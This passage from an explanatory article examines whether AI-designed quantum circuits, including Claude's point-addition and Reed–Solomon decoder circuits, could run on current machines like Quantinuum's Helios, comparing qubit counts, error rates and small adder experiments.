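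A circuit's usefulness depends partly on things outside the circuit. The HHL algorithm, for example, leaves the solution to a system of equations in the weights of a superposition. Reading out every number would take so many runs that the algorithm would lose its speed advantage, so it only helps someone who needs a summary, such as an average. A better circuit for the HHL angle doesn't change that. Similarly, a successful run of the Reed–Solomon decoder wouldn't show that anyone needs the optimization problems it helps to solve.

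### Why can't anyone run the full circuits yet?

Helios has 98 physical qubits. The Quantum Insider's *Illuminating Helios* (2025) reports that Quantinuum used them to make 94 logical qubits with one encoding and 48 with another. The first encoding leaves four qubits to spare, so it can detect an error but not correct it, and the machine has to discard the run. The second encoding can correct errors. Quantum Computing Report's *Quantinuum Launches Helios Quantum Computer with Industry Leading Fidelity and Singapore Partnership* lists a simulation of magnetism on 50 error-detected logical qubits, which performed better than unencoded qubits.

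Quantinuum could correct 48 logical qubits. Claude's 935-qubit circuit needs almost 20 times that number, and the Hermitian-code decoder needs about 50 times that number, even after its 79-fold reduction.

Error rates are the other obstacle. According to Křelina, Quantinuum reached a logical fidelity of 99.9995 percent on Helios in October 2026, or about five uncorrected errors per million operations. Its best error rate a month earlier was ten times higher. At five errors per million, the four million Toffoli gates in one point addition would produce about 20 errors. If errors are independent, the chance of an error-free run is e⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million.

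The real number would probably be much higher. A Toffoli gate is harder to perform than most logical operations because it needs a magic state, and error rates vary widely between operations and codes. For another Quantinuum code, Quantum Computing Report gives about 280 errors per million Clifford gates, a quarter of the rate for unencoded gates on the same hardware. Four million operations at that rate would produce about 1,100 errors.

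The estimate of 20 also leaves out errors in qubits that are waiting. While one Toffoli gate acts, more than 900 other logical qubits have to hold their values. If each failed five times per million gate times, a single point addition would have about 19,000 errors.

Helios also cannot combine its best error rate with its largest number of logical qubits. Quantinuum set the record-low error rate with a colour code, a relative of the surface code. A common version of the distance-5 colour code uses 19 physical qubits per logical qubit, so Helios, with 98 physical qubits, has room for at most five logical qubits.

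(One omission makes the estimate too pessimistic. Some errors do no harm, such as a wrong sign on a qubit just before the machine reads it as 0 or 1.)

These numbers could improve quickly. Quantinuum found that each increase in the code's distance cut the remaining errors about twelvefold. If that continued, two more increases would reduce the 20 errors to 0.14, and four would reduce the 19,000 to about one. But each increase takes more physical qubits, and larger machines may have kinds of error that small ones don't. Quantinuum expects to launch a fault-tolerant computer called Apollo by 2029, and says Helios already performs at the level planned for Apollo.

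### What could an early fault-tolerant machine run?

Early fault-tolerant processors should manage about a million logical operations, according to the projection that Shirobokov and colleagues cite. Suppose that means an average of one error per million operations. If only T and Toffoli gates count as operations, the chances of an error-free run are:

| Computation | T or Toffoli gates | Chance of no error |
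|---|---|---|
| Arcsine circuit from Google's agents | 3,698 | 99.6% |
| Claude's Reed–Solomon decoder | 440,000 | 64% |
| Full optimization run with that decoder (rough estimate) | 1.06 million | 35% |
| Claude's point addition | 4.0 million | 2% |
| 28 point additions | 112 million | Less than 1 in 10⁴⁸ |

A success rate of 35 percent would be enough for the optimization algorithm. The operator could repeat the run and keep the best answer, because an ordinary computer can easily count how many conditions each proposed polynomial satisfies.

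The table overstates the larger circuits' chances of an error-free run because it leaves out Clifford gates and waiting qubits. If every Toffoli gate came with four other operations, the decoder's chance would fall from 64 to 11 percent. The arcsine circuit would fare better. Counting all 100 of its qubits during each of its 3,698 T gates gives about 370,000 chances for an error, and the run would still succeed 69 percent of the time.

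Numerical functions are therefore the most likely of these subroutines to run at full size first, but even they would need a machine with around 100 good logical qubits, about twice as many as Helios has corrected at once. Claude's HHL angle circuit also has to compute an arcsine, so it may be similar in size, depending on how many bits of precision its task requires.

### What would a scaled-down run show?

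Claude's constructions could run sooner on shorter numbers. The adders run on Helios give an idea of what such an experiment would involve. Nelson and colleagues, at the University of New Mexico and Sandia National Laboratories, ran Cuccaro's adder there on numbers of one to five bits. They used two small error-detecting codes because neither code alone has every gate the adder needs. For each Toffoli gate, the machine teleported a logical qubit between the codes three times, using entanglement and measurements to transfer the qubit's state.

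The machine stopped a run as soon as it detected an error. At the end, the researchers checked that the qubit for the first carry had returned to 0, which is a physical version of the evaluator's ancilla check.

In the runs that passed, the encoded one-bit adder failed about 0.006 percent of the time, more than 50 times less often than the unencoded one. That figure rests on a single failure and excludes some batches in which Helios performed unusually badly. The encoded adders also did better at two and three bits, but slightly worse at four and five. The share of runs that had to be discarded rose quickly with the size of the adder. Just over 60 percent passed at one bit, but only about 1 percent at five bits, where the circuit has just ten Toffoli gates. Helios has enough qubits for an 11-bit adder, but almost no runs would have passed.

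The experiment revealed several effects that a Toffoli count doesn't measure. Quantinuum's compiler, which translates a program into the machine's own gates, produced better or worse circuits depending on how the researchers wrote the program, so they simulated several equivalent versions before choosing one. Helios performed operations one at a time, even those that could have run in parallel. The unusually bad batches suggest that errors came in bursts, whereas simple formulas assume that errors are independent.

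The carry check also suggests that searches that minimize qubits could remove ones that help detect errors. Cuccaro's adder works without the first carry qubit, and later designers removed it to save space. On Helios, however, that qubit caught errors the codes missed. In many places in the circuit, it raised the number of simultaneous errors the system could detect from one to three. Claude's score doesn't count error detection, so the search would tend to remove such a qubit if it could do so without adding gates.

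If a small version of Claude's circuits cleared ancillas by measurement, running it on hardware could test operations that the Sandia experiment didn't. The machine would have to measure a qubit partway through the circuit and apply any correction while preserving the rest of the superposition. The Sandia experiment used Cuccaro's adder, which clears its carries with gates.

Hardware can already measure and react thousands of times in one computation. Křelina describes an experiment by Rutgers University, IBM and others that controlled up to 100 qubits with nearly 5,000 measurements and resets. Gidney's 256-bit adder needs only 256 measurements. But the experiment used feedback to steer a chaotic system into an orderly state, which is a different task from preserving a superposition with all its signs intact. Sandia Lab News (2026) reports that Sandia researchers developed a way to benchmark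 measurements of this kind on Helios. One of them, Robin Blume-Kohout, considers reliability more important than speed in today's machines.

Nelson and colleagues added only definite numbers, so they did not test whether the adder keeps phases correct. Definite inputs also let them load each bit just before the circuit needed it and read each answer bit as soon as it was ready. With superpositions as inputs, the qubits would have had to hold their states much longer. A demanding test of Claude's circuits would start from a superposition, compute and clear the answer, and then check for interference.

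Running a small version successfully on hardware would not show that the full circuit works. The failure rates of the five-bit adders departed from the pattern at one to four bits, and the researchers could only partly explain why. Some of Claude's savings also exist only at full size. For example, the cutoff at 533 rounds of divsteps suits 256-bit inputs, and an 8-bit version would need a different cutoff with a different failure rate. An ordinary computer can fully simulate circuits of up to about 40 qubits, so a hardware run at that scale would test the machine more than Claude's design.

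### AI-designed circuits that did run

Other researchers have run AI-designed circuits on quantum computers, but the circuits were small and their task tolerated more error. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers* describes work by Quantinuum, NVIDIA and Pfizer on imipramine, an antidepressant. Their language models write circuits that prepare an approximation of the molecule's lowest-energy state. A quantum computer needs this approximation before it can estimate the energy.

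The team trained the models on roughly 13,000 to 15,700 circuits at each size of 12, 14 and 16 qubits. These circuits came from ADAPT-VQE, an established method that builds a circuit through repeated adjustments. The models produce a whole circuit in one step, which is thousands of times faster. The team also used reinforcement learning to reward the smaller of its two models for lower energies, and its circuits often beat the ones it had learned from.

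The researchers then ran representative circuits on Helios, which showed that an existing machine can execute them. They could judge the circuits' quality without the hardware, because a 16-qubit state takes only 65,536 numbers to describe and a laptop can calculate its energy. Approximate answers are also useful in this task, since a slightly wrong state can still give a reasonable energy, whereas one flipped bit in point addition gives the wrong point. The work covers a single molecule, and each number of qubits needs its own trained model.

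An earlier project used a method closer to the Claude study's. *Quantum State Preparation via Large-Language-Model-Driven Evolution* (2025) describes a search in which a language model proposed circuits and a program scored them on accuracy and complexity. For a chain of nine interacting spins, the search found an eight-layer circuit with four adjustable parameters. The state it prepared had a fidelity of 0.982 with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also tested their approach on Zuchongzhi, a Chinese superconducting processor.

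In a separate project, Claude learned to control the lasers of a real quantum computer and could tune the machine much faster than a person, according to Dexter (2026), *ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека*. That is evidence about operating hardware and has no bearing on whether the circuits in the October preprint would run well.

### Is the missing run a weakness?

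It isn't unusual in this field to improve a circuit without running it on hardware. Peter Shor published his factoring algorithm in 1994, long before anyone had a machine that could run it on numbers of practical interest, and governments later began replacing vulnerable ciphers because such algorithms could break them. The FeMoco estimates fell by a factor of about 150,000 without anyone running the full calculation. Shirobokov and colleagues argue that the arrival of useful applications depends as much on better algorithms as on better hardware. Estimates also help engineers decide what to build. If circuit designers waited for a machine with thousands of logical qubits, the engineers building it would have little idea which operations to make fast.

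The adders on Helios suggest a limit to this defence. Nelson and colleagues conclude that designers should develop the algorithm and the machine together. With their carry qubit, saving a resource in the design would have made the computation less reliable on hardware. The lack of a hardware run doesn't undermine Claude's counts, but it means nobody knows which of the savings would worsen something the score didn't measure.

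Claims about dates, such as Anthropic's claim that practical quantum computers could arrive sooner, need more caution. A better circuit lowers the size and quality a machine needs to be useful, which can bring the date forward if that circuit was the bottleneck. It doesn't help anyone build the machine faster.

The Reed–Solomon decoder, for example, uses 12 times fewer Toffoli gates, so it can tolerate an error rate about 12 times higher. That is the same benefit as one increase in code distance on Helios. The gain is substantial for software alone, but Quantinuum reported a similar, tenfold improvement after a single month of work on its hardware. A forecast of the date would therefore depend at least as much on how long the hardware keeps improving.

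Anthropic's claim is most plausible for the optimization algorithm that uses this decoder, since the new circuit could bring a full run close to what early machines are projected to handle. It is least plausible for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, where an earlier published circuit beats Claude's 935-qubit design on both counts.
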